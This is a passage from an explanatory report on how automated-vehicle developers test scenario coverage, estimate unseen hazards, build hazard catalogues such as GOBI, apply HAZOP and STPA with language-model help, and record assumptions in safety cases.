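A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so engineers have to choose which to run. Hungar wants them to concentrate on risk, which he calculates by multiplying how often a concrete scenario occurs, how likely it is to end in a crash and how severe the crash would be. In his illustration of a car cutting in, the risk peaks when the gap is about 9 metres and the other car is about 4 m/s slower. Tighter cut-ins are more dangerous but rarer. He acknowledges that the calculation would need a complete test specification, and that there were few valid data on frequency and only rough models of severity.

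PEGASUS planned to vary all the logical scenarios automatically in simulation and repeat selected ones on a closed course. It also planned drives on real roads, with no direct link to the library, to look for "surprises". Through these drives, the project could find events missing from its library.

### Testing every pair of values

The simplest coverage figure is the number of attribute-value combinations tested divided by the number possible. If a scenario has ten attributes and each has five possible values, such as five levels of rain, there are 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need more than 18 years to run them all.

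Testers can instead make sure that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together at least once. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 of these combinations.

A simple design handles six attributes in 25 tests. The tester picks two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 4 and gives the six attributes the values

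a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. There are 25 ways to choose a and b. The values of any two attributes are enough to work out a and b, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one test. With ten attributes, some have to share a formula. The tester can run the design a second time and give different formulas to the attributes that shared one in the first round. Fifty tests then cover every pair, instead of nearly ten million for every combination.

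Covering pairs of conditions is a sensible target if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. But Waymo's collision with a utility pole depended on four conditions at once. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, so fifty tests can cover at most 8 percent of them.

The share of these tests that a car passes is also a poor estimate of how it will perform on the road. In the design above, a fifth of the tests have the heaviest rain, however rarely it falls. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the mix of test cases changes a score, using a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. It scores 94 percent on a test set that is mostly cats and 86 percent on one that is mostly dogs. He proposes adding probabilities to the list of conditions, so that testers can draw situations in realistic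 proportions. That requires data on how often each condition occurs, and the tests still cover only the conditions on the list.

### The eleventh attribute

Suppose a company runs all 9,765,625 combinations and reports 100 percent coverage. In every test, the other vehicles drive under their own power. Then a Waymo car hits a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards, and the company adds an eleventh attribute for how a vehicle is being moved, also with five values. There are now 48,828,125 combinations, and coverage drops to 20 percent. If the company had tested only pairs, its coverage would have dropped to 85 percent, because its fifty tests would have included 1,175 of the 1,375 pairs.

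Neither the car nor the tests changed. The earlier figure of 100 percent provided no information about towed vehicles because the calculation did not include them. Running more tests on the original ten attributes would not have changed this.

A listed attribute can also cover less than its name implies. *Ontology-based Structuring of the Operational Domain*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and Böde, describes work from a successor to PEGASUS in which "heavy rain" starts at 20 millimetres per hour. In the British taxonomy that Khastgir describes, it starts at 7.6. A company that tested at 10 millimetres per hour could claim to have covered heavy rain under the British definition but not under the other. Neurohr and colleagues also point out that German law does not count a children's bicycle as a vehicle. A library that used the legal definition of "vehicle" would leave out a child on a small bike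 unless it had another category for one.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They used drone recordings of cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. Treating each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated car, they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, including cut-ins. They labelled these with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their first measure is

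coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag and category, n is the number required, and the sum runs over all 180 combinations. With n set to 10, coverage was 100 percent. The only tags for types of road user were "car" and "truck", so the figure leaves out motorcycles and people on foot.

Their second measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, was only about 75 percent. In the remaining moments, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100 percent.

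The second measure is more useful for finding omissions because it compares the categories with recordings instead of another list. But broad categories make a high score easy to get. De Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, would cover every moment while leaving out nearly everything important. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data and scenarios contain all the relevant details, and leave measuring completeness to future research.

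Software that groups recordings automatically has a similar limit. Its coverage depends on whether engineers have chosen a complete set of numerical features to describe each recording, according to the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type:

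P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet records 1,000 unusual events and 60 types occur once each, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 60 / 1,000, or 6 percent.

This works because, if one of the 1,000 events is removed at random, the chance that the other 999 do not include its type is 60 in 1,000. The estimate is therefore exactly right, on average, for a sample of 999 events. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a limit on the resulting bias, which is about 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 events. They also used a search algorithm to find estimators whose average squared error was about 80 percent of Good–Turing's.

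The formula assumes that events are independent and come from an unchanging mix. Robotaxi fleets often violate both assumptions. Five Waymo cars entered the same kind of closed construction zone in Phoenix on one day. A company that starts service in a snowier city changes the mix of events.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they separate cut-ins by speed, weather and vehicle instead of filing them all under one heading, many more types will occur only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from body-worn motion sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings first into 14 activities and then, by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, into 78 finer states. The share of activity in states with few recordings rose, and with still finer categories about 95 percent of activity fell into states with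 fewer than five recordings. The data are not from driving, but the same would apply to a scenario library, where an engineer who files the towed pickup under "pickup" would not count it as a new type.

The "rule of three" applies to a single named event that has not happened. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

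p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If an event never occurs in 1,000 trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 0.3 percent per trial. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support, with the same confidence, a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, that the probability is constant, and that somebody would notice the event if it occurred. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, adds that the system and the way people use it must also stay the same. A new software release breaks this condition. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an update in August 2025, so miles driven with earlier software were weak evidence about that behaviour.

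For the same 1,000 events, the rule of three puts any one missing type at no more than about 0.3 percent, while Good–Turing puts all the missing types together at 6 percent. That 6 percent could consist of 20 types at 0.3 percent each or 6,000 types at 0.001 percent each. Testing would take far longer to find the 6,000 rarer types.

### When surprises are too many and too rare

Koopman (2018) uses this difference to argue against relying on test mileage. In slides for a NASA workshop, he compares two imaginary cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both then drive a billion test miles, and their developers fix every problem they find.

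| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between occurrences of each | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Found in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1 percent |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The second car has had about 1,000 unsafe surprises and as many repairs, but is barely safer. Before the repairs, it matched the first car on miles per incident, the usual measure.

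A Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two cars. Nearly all the second car's surprises would be of types that had occurred only once, so the chance of its next surprise being a new type would be about 99 percent. For the first car, it would be close to zero. A developer could make this comparison long before finishing a billion miles, provided its engineers do not group different problems under one heading.

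Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", a pattern in which very rare types of event add up to a large share of all events. His example also assumes that each fix removes only one surprise. If the 100,000 surprises instead formed 1,000 families of 100, and one fix removed a whole family, a billion miles would reveal about 63 percent of the families, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman recommends generalising from recorded events to classes of unusual situation. The benefit depends on whether the fix works for the whole class, and Waymo's repeated recalls over closed roads suggest that this is hard.

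His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" for such situations. A remote operator can deal with an event that nobody listed, but only if the car detects that it needs help and stays safe while it waits.

### Comparing traffic scenes as graphs

Lists of attributes are poorly suited to describing scenes with varying numbers of road users. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each scene as a graph, with points for road users and links for the relations between them. A road user can lead or follow another, travel beside it in a neighbouring lane, or travel in the opposite direction. Software then searches each graph for 18 patterns that the researchers defined by hand, such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles at an intersection.

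They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, with 2,050 scenes that they generated in the CARLA simulator. All the scenes were 11 seconds long, and the simulated ones had 20 to 60 vehicles. The 18 patterns accounted for 62 percent of the road users overall. The comparison also revealed what the simulation lacked:

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
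|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposing traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A vehicle ahead moving out of the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Checking only whether each pattern occurred at least once would probably have missed the last gap, since 0.3 percent of 2,050 scenes is still about six scenes. The simulation also had few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s in scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, although such speeds were common in the recordings.

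The researchers also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. This could identify unusual scenes without hand-made patterns. They checked the network by looking at plots and pairs of similar scenes, but did not report a coverage figure for it.

The graphs record relations between any two nearby road users, so they could link a Nissan with a pedestrian in its path, as in San Francisco. But all the relations are based on lanes, and none means "crossing". A person crossing mid-block would appear as ahead in a lane or travelling beside the car, or would have no link at all. The trained network uses four types of road user, and a towed pickup would have to count as an ordinary vehicle. Comparing graphs of simulated and recorded scenes can expose a gap in the simulation, but not a relation that both sets of graphs leave out.

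### Do generated scenarios contain anything new?

Developers increasingly use generative models to write scenarios. An engineer might ask a language model for "a dangerous cut-in on a wet motorway" and get a script for a simulator to run. Other models learn from recorded traffic and produce new movements, or search for the movements most likely to make the car crash.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys. They found that language models can turn ordinary descriptions into working test scenarios with much less manual effort, but that there is no standard way to measure the results and too little coverage of scenarios specific to an operational design domain (ODD). A scenario may also read well but be physically impossible, for example if a car turns more sharply than its tyres allow.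 The review proposes scores for academic influence, reproducibility and ODD coverage. The first two assess the research more than the scenarios, and a coverage score based on a list of operating conditions does not reward adding new conditions to the list.

Whether these models can produce hazards outside the designers' categories probably depends on the type of model. A model that only varies the numbers in the cut-in's logical scenario cannot produce a towed pickup. A model trained on recorded traffic can produce one only if the recordings contain something similar and the labels preserve the difference. A language model has a better chance, because its training text includes accident reports, news and ordinary conversation about driving. If asked what could go wrong in a cut-in, it could suggest a ladder sliding off the other car's roof.

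A language model can suggest hazards outside the designers' categories, but the later steps of a typical test process are likely to force its suggestions back into them. If the simulator has no ladder, the script may use a box instead or fail to run. If the library has no attribute for loose loads, the engineers may file the result as another cut-in, which leaves the coverage figure unchanged.

Developers could measure this by counting how many generated scenarios need an object, action or relation that the library lacked. A low count would show that the system was mostly recombining what the designers had already listed, even if it had written a million scenarios. Developers could also remove a few known hazards from the library and check how often the model proposes them. Neither test requires a new type of model, and the second would work with hazards from recalls that happened after the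 model's training ended.

### What manufacturers are supposed to foresee

No library can include every possible event, so regulators need a rule for which omissions are acceptable. They commonly ask whether a crash was "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable". ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, uses this approach for limited-access highways. Its benchmark for what is preventable is a competent and careful human driver.

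The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the goal as matching a competent human driver by preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths within the ODD.

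The rules consist of a UN regulation and a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the first as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each participating country has to put the global technical regulation into effect through its own regulatory process. Its adoption at the UN therefore does not by itself change US law.

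UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, gives a numerical test for whether a crash is preventable. Its guidance on cut-ins models a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g. In the concrete cut-in above, with the other car 4 m/s slower, this driver would use up about 6.7 metres of the gap before matching its speed. A crash from a 9-metre gap would therefore count as preventable, but one from a 6-metre gap would not. A computer that started braking after 0.2 seconds could avoid both, so a well-designed machine could prevent some crashes that this test classes as unpreventable.

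"Foreseeable" is harder to quantify. Engineers can set a minimum frequency only for types of events they already know about. If a manufacturer could define "foreseeable" as whatever its scenario library contains, leaving a scenario out would also excuse the resulting crash. Whether an event is foreseeable also depends on how narrowly someone describes it, as with Cruise's crash.

In 2023, Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed a different test, called a reasonable-driver standard. For each crash, it compares what the automated car did with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done. If that driver would have avoided the harm, the manufacturer can be liable for negligence, even if its fleet is safer than human drivers on average. Koopman (2024) suggests that the public already judges crashes this way, with people asking whether they would have made the same mistake.

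| | Foreseeable and preventable | Reasonable driver |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Approving a system before sale | Assigning liability after a crash |
| What it examines | Types of scenario | One actual event |
| Role of the scenario library | Evidence of what the manufacturer considered | No defence if a careful driver would have coped |
| Main weakness | Can miss unlisted types of event | Somebody may already be hurt |

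The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the San Francisco crash. Cruise's staff considered it unforeseeable, but under the reasonable-driver standard that would not excuse the car for driving on after the impact without checking. People can respond sensibly to events they have never imagined, and the standard requires similar general caution from the car.

The reasonable-driver standard doesn't give engineers a list of tests, and its results may be uncertain until a court decides a case. The UN approach requires evidence earlier, but regulators have to check what the manufacturer's library leaves out. They could compare it with public crash records, other companies' recalls and the manufacturer's own logs. After Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, for instance, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a chain across a driveway was unforeseeable.

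## A hazard catalogue built from guidewords and dashcam videos

Crash records and recalls reveal gaps in a scenario library only after something has gone wrong. In May 2026, Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, published a method for finding hazards earlier and a catalogue of the hazards he had found with it. He calls the method GOBI, for guideword- and ontology-based identification. A guideword is a prompt, such as "unsecured" or "malfunctioning", that analysts apply to each part of a scene to help them think of what could go wrong.

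### The five steps

1. Build an ontology of whatever can be on or near a road, including road users, stray objects, weather, buildings and social events such as protests.
2. Apply the guidewords to its elements and keep the combinations that make sense.
3. Analyse each remaining hazard, including its causes, its effects and the right response.
4. Search the internet for recordings of it and check that they are genuine.
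5. Annotate the recordings, and add any new elements, guidewords or hazards that they reveal.

Czarnecki started from an ontology that his laboratory released in 2018. His published list has 98 guidewords, from specific ones such as "leaking" and "fishtailing" to vague ones such as "unusual" and "dangerous". The second step pairs each guideword with each element, so 200 elements (a number chosen for illustration) would produce 19,600 combinations, many as meaningless as "fatigued manhole". A language model can help combine the words, but analysts have to discard the implausible results.

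### An exploding manhole

The combination of "exploding" and "manhole" describes a real hazard, even though it sounds far-fetched. Czarnecki notes that firefighters in New York City answered almost 4,000 calls about manhole explosions from 2009 to 2018, or about one a day.

In his analysis, methane or gas from smouldering cable insulation collects in the manhole shaft until a spark ignites it. The blast can overturn a car, drive the cover through its floor, or throw the cover tens of metres into the air and onto other traffic, and it leaves an open hole in the road. Smoke sometimes rises from the cover for minutes beforehand. An automated car should therefore recognise the smoke and keep its distance, and if the manhole explodes, track the flying cover and avoid the hole. A perception model with labels for both manholes and smoke could still miss the warning if nothing in the system connected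 the two.

The search for recordings revealed related hazards. The catalogue now lists 11 manhole conditions, including a bouncing cover and a pedestrian climbing out.

Annotators give each hazard in a recording a start and end time. In one dashcam video, from a freeway in Burlington, Ontario, a truck blows a tyre and veers into oncoming traffic. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions in less than four seconds, including the blowout, a dust cloud and the collision with a fixed object. Vision-language models can suggest labels, but Czarnecki found that they often misidentify objects or miss important cues, so people still have to check the labels. Annotators may also have to revisit finished recordings when a new category is added.

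### Why most of the hazards came from recordings

The catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. Czarnecki identified about 100 of the conditions in the first pass through the guidewords, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. He found the rest, about 71 percent, while searching for recordings and studying them.

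This split suggests that using guidewords to imagine hazards misses much of what happens on real roads, even with a language model's help. Analysts can apply a guideword only to an element that somebody has listed, but a dashcam can also record elements that nobody thought to list.

However, it was not a controlled comparison. Czarnecki does not report how long each phase took, and a second pass through the guidewords might have produced many of the same hazards. The search for recordings also started from the hazards of the first pass, so the guidewords contributed to what it found. The totals also depend on naming, since "passing on shoulder" and "overtaking on shoulder" are separate entries.

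A controlled version would have two teams work separately for the same number of hours, one with guidewords and one with recordings. The overlap between their lists would also indicate how much both had missed. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards, and m hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the guideword team finds 100 hazards, the recordings team finds 250, and 50 are on both lists. The recordings team has found half of the guideword team's hazards, so it has probably found about half of all hazards. That makes the total about 500, of which the two teams have found 300. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams tend to notice the same striking hazards, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

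### HAZOP and STPA

GOBI's use of guidewords comes from the older hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a systematic examination of a planned or existing process. Analysts apply words such as "more", "less", "late" and "none" to the parameters of a design. In a chemical plant, "none" and "coolant flow" give "no coolant flow". The analysts record this deviation in a worksheet with its causes, consequences and safeguards, and recommend changes. GOBI applies a much wider set of words to the vehicle's surroundings, which a design document may barely mention.

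System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with accidents that can happen even when no component has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

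A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) illustrate them with automatic emergency braking in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. The system may fail to brake, brake when there is no risk of a collision, brake too late, or brake for too long or too short a time. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to them.

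### A person trapped under a stopped car

Suppose a robotaxi has hit someone and stopped with the person underneath, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco. Analysts could reach this hazard by all three methods:

| | HAZOP | STPA | GOBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The software's record of where the person is | The control action "pull over" | The element "pedestrian" |
| Prompt | "None" | Provided, but leads to a hazard | "Trapped", "dragging" |
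| Result | The software has no position for the person | The car pulls over with someone underneath | "Pedestrian underride entrapment and dragging" |
| What the analysts need beforehand | A design that tracks people after an impact | The idea that someone could be under the car | The right guidewords |

HAZOP's weak point is its reliance on the design. If the engineers never planned to track people after an impact, their documents don't mention it, and the analysts have nothing to apply the guideword "none" to.

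STPA gives the most detailed account of what the car could do wrong. Pulling over is dangerous if a person is under the car, and premature if nobody has checked for one. If the car stops too soon, a wheel may be resting on the person. If it never pulls over, it may block an ambulance. But an unsafe control action also has to include a context, which the method does not supply. Analysts who consider only traffic behind the car could fill in all four types of unsafe control action without thinking of a person beneath it.

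GOBI provides that context. Its catalogue also has an entry called "post crash vehicle movement", which is close to what Cruise's car did. But GOBI covers hazards outside the automated vehicle, so it is less suited to identifying which of the car's own actions would make matters worse. Czarnecki therefore suggests using it before STPA.

### A test with less hindsight

The exercise is too easy because people in the field have known since 2023 that this can happen. Koopman's analysis of the Cruise crash is the first entry in Czarnecki's reference list, and Czarnecki added guidewords throughout the project, so "trapped" and "dragging" may be there because of that crash. The HAZOP and STPA columns have the same problem, since anyone who knows the answer can choose a starting point that leads to it.

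Gaps in the catalogue are better evidence than matches, because hindsight could only have helped to fill them. Going by the names of its entries, the catalogue comes close to five other situations that Uber's or Waymo's cars handled badly, but does not quite include them:

| Situation | Closest entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block | "Pedestrian in unusual location on road", "pedestrian darting into vehicle path" | A steady, ordinary crossing |
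| Pickup towed at a fixed angle | "Towed vehicle fishtailing", "towed vehicle separation" | An angle that stays the same |
| Chain or gate across a private road | "Roadblock", "yellow caution tape spanned over roadway" | Chains and gates |
| Freeway lane closed with cones | "Unmarked construction site", "improper or misplaced temporary signage" | A properly marked closure |
| Police slowing all freeway traffic | "Vehicle improperly overtaking emergency vehicle" | A moving police car that closes the road |

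The last row is the fairest test, because that event happened in November 2026, six months after the catalogue came out.

The published guidewords could have led analysts to some of these situations. "Poorly visible" fits a chain, but only if the ontology includes chains. "Unusual" fits the towed pickup, but "unusual towed vehicle" is too vague to turn into a test. The steady crossing and the well-marked closure may be missing because Czarnecki designed GOBI to find unusual conditions, and a human driver would find these two unremarkable. Some of the worst failures so far have nonetheless involved ordinary conditions.

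### How well language models analyse hazards

Several research groups have measured how well language models do this work with little human help. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and had it write 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They also accepted 49 of 50 scenarios as correct and useful, even though in 22 of the 50 the model had used hazards from unrelated systems that were also in its prompt, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data.

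Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models write HAZOP worksheets from the same industrial piping diagram. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid, so similarity is a poor measure of whether the analysis is right. Google's Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates.

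*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, collected 3,000 cases of unintended drive force from the car industry and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Each model had to describe the hazard, then rate its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough, and the others run from A to D.

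The models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing the chain of events, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. That low score is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models often write plausible hazard descriptions. One explanation is that the score measures agreement with an expert's text, so a plausible description can score badly if it leaves out a slope or a slippery road.

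The models' best score for the risk class was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and similar facts scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. More worryingly, the models sometimes put serious hazards in the lowest class. With three worked examples in the prompt, they did this to 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had placed in classes A to C, and the rate rose to 41.0 percent when they also had to write out their reasoning first.

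Experts do not always agree on these ratings either. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time. They were checking existing analyses, so they would probably have agreed less often if they had done the analyses themselves.

Wu and colleagues gave the models every situation in advance, so their results don't show whether a model would think of a situation the analysts had left out. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* is more encouraging about that kind of task. Product-safety professionals rated ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. ChatGPT was generally better at brainstorming possible failures than at giving guidance, which they found too generic and "occasionally outlandish".

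*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes STPA software designed to prevent omissions. The software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model has to fill in each one or justify leaving it out. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a model also writes the list of controllers and actions, and the software creates no entries for anything the model leaves off that list. GOBI has the same weakness if its ontology lacks an element.

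### Combining people and models

Qi and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model helps human analysts. They compared ChatGPT's results with a published human analysis of automatic emergency braking. After a single request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the human analysts had found. When experts guided it through the steps, checked each answer and asked follow-up questions, the combined analysis included everything in the published one and more.

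That result is from 2023, and newer models should do better. The guided version also took more time and skill, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra human work. None of these experiments compared two similar teams working on the same system for the same number of hours, with only one team using a model.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a simple argument for combining the two. If a person finds 80 percent of hazards and a model finds 70 percent, together they find

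1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94

or 94 percent. This assumes that the model is just as likely to find a hazard that the person missed as any other. If it finds only 30 percent of those, the total is 86 percent, and if it finds none of them, the total stays at 80. Both may well miss the same hazards, since a model learns largely from what people have written.

The order in which people and the model work may matter too. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from a model's draft tend to search within its categories and spend most of their time checking what is already there. He estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 percent of their effort, but this figure is an unmeasured assumption in a theoretical model. He also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He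 recommends that people finish their own analysis before they read the model's. If he is right, GPT's help with GOBI's first pass could be one reason that pass produced only about 100 hazards.

Models also produce drafts faster than people can review them. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If each row took five minutes to check, an engineer would need almost 17 hours to review them all.

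### What shared videos leave out

Czarnecki accepts that his catalogue will always be incomplete. He regards the bias in shared videos as mostly helpful, because people upload what surprised them and he was looking for surprises. What surprises people also varies by region. People riding on the roof of a van may be fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa, but would be an edge case in North America.

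Somebody also has to notice the event, and the recording has to survive. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a similar bias in voluntary aviation reports, which favour hazards that people noticed and survived. Dashcam videos are less biased towards events that people survived, since a witness can upload footage of a crash that killed somebody else. But a single camera shows only part of a scene and may miss the cause of an event.

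The bias makes the number of videos useless for measuring how often a hazard occurs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a search finds 30 videos of people riding on the outside of cars and 3 of manhole fires. If people upload videos of 1 in 100 rides but only 1 in 10,000 fires, there were 3,000 rides and 30,000 fires, so the fires were ten times as common despite appearing in fewer videos. Engineers who want to rank the hazards by risk need expert judgement or other data, such as fire department records.

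Most of the recordings also show human drivers, so the catalogue mainly describes what is dangerous for them. It lists "failure to stop for school bus" among other drivers' illegal manoeuvres, although Waymo's own cars have done the same. Hazards that affect only machines are even less likely to appear. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes an ordinary road sign for a vehicle, but a human driver would have no reason to upload a video of that sign.

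## Recording assumptions and checking them in operation

Guideword methods, dashcam videos and crash reports can all reveal an unstated assumption. Developers then have to write it down in a form that evidence can contradict. "Pedestrians normally use crosswalks" is too vague to test because "normally" is undefined. A testable version is "Fewer than 1 in 100 people who cross this street do so more than 10 metres from a crosswalk", which a few days of recordings could refute.

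### From a traffic law to a stopping rule

Salem and colleagues propose a method called Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis for recording what an automated car should do and why. Developers start from a source such as a traffic law, work out what it requires in a particular scenario, and document each interpretation they make. They store the result in two linked ontologies. One describes the road, including its lanes, signs and road users. The other contains facts about the situation, the manoeuvres available to the car and the source that justifies each one.

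Their example is section 26 of Germany's road traffic regulation. Drivers must let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a marked crossing. The law leaves "foreseeably" open to interpretation, so Salem and colleagues assumed that standing near the crossing indicates an intention to use it. They turned this reading into four rules:

1. If the painted lines of a crossing are in the zone ahead of the car, the car should detect them.
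2. If the car has detected the lines and the blue crossing sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car should keep its lane and stop.

A program called a reasoner applies the rules to a scene and checks them for contradictions. "Near" depends on a grid of zones around the car, not on a distance in metres. To count as near the crossing, the pedestrian must be in the zone beside it.

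In the first test scenario, the pedestrian is at the crossing, and the reasoner concludes that the car should stop. In the second, the pedestrian steps into the road between the car and the crossing. The third rule no longer applies, so the car keeps its lane and speed, as specified, and hits the pedestrian. The rules are consistent in both scenarios, but consistency doesn't ensure that they correctly describe how people cross roads.

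The languages Salem and colleagues use follow an open-world assumption, under which an unstated fact is unknown rather than false. In the second scenario, the pedestrian's intention is therefore unknown. The car still has to act, and this specification let it carry on as if there were none. A system can thus reintroduce the closed-world assumption when it turns logic into action.

Salem and colleagues removed the pedestrian's location from the third rule, so any pedestrian in the scene now counts as intending to cross. German courts have sometimes allowed people to cross outside the markings, which supports the change. But the car now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a friend. A better rule would need more information, such as the pedestrian's posture.

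Writing the assumption down made the error easy to locate. The case study is weaker evidence that the method finds errors, because Salem and colleagues chose the scenario that revealed this one. A team that hadn't thought of that scenario would have had a consistent specification and no warning. The case study covers only two scenarios and one section of the traffic code, and the developers had to model each scenario by hand.

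Once the cars are on the road, engineers can test the third rule by using the cars' logs to count the people who crossed when the rule did not predict it and the people who stayed put when it did. The revised rule should reduce the first number and increase the second, so a company that tracked only missed pedestrians would overlook the increase in false predictions.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

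Companies that write down hundreds of assumptions also need to record which safety claims depend on them. They can do this in a safety case, a structured argument that the UN's new rules for automated driving require. A safety case has to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 is the organisation's standard for products that operate without human supervision.

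A safety case is usually structured as a tree of claims. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on freeways. Below it is a claim that the car does not enter closed lanes, which depends on claims about the map and about the car's ability to recognise cones. Test results and other evidence support the claims at the bottom. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case for a whole fleet contains answers to thousands of questions about how the system responds, including what timing assumptions it uses and what evidence supports them.

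UL 4600 also requires developers to keep testing the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain, each indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold, and developers attach it to a claim in the safety case. The logic works in only one direction:

threshold crossed ⇒ claim false

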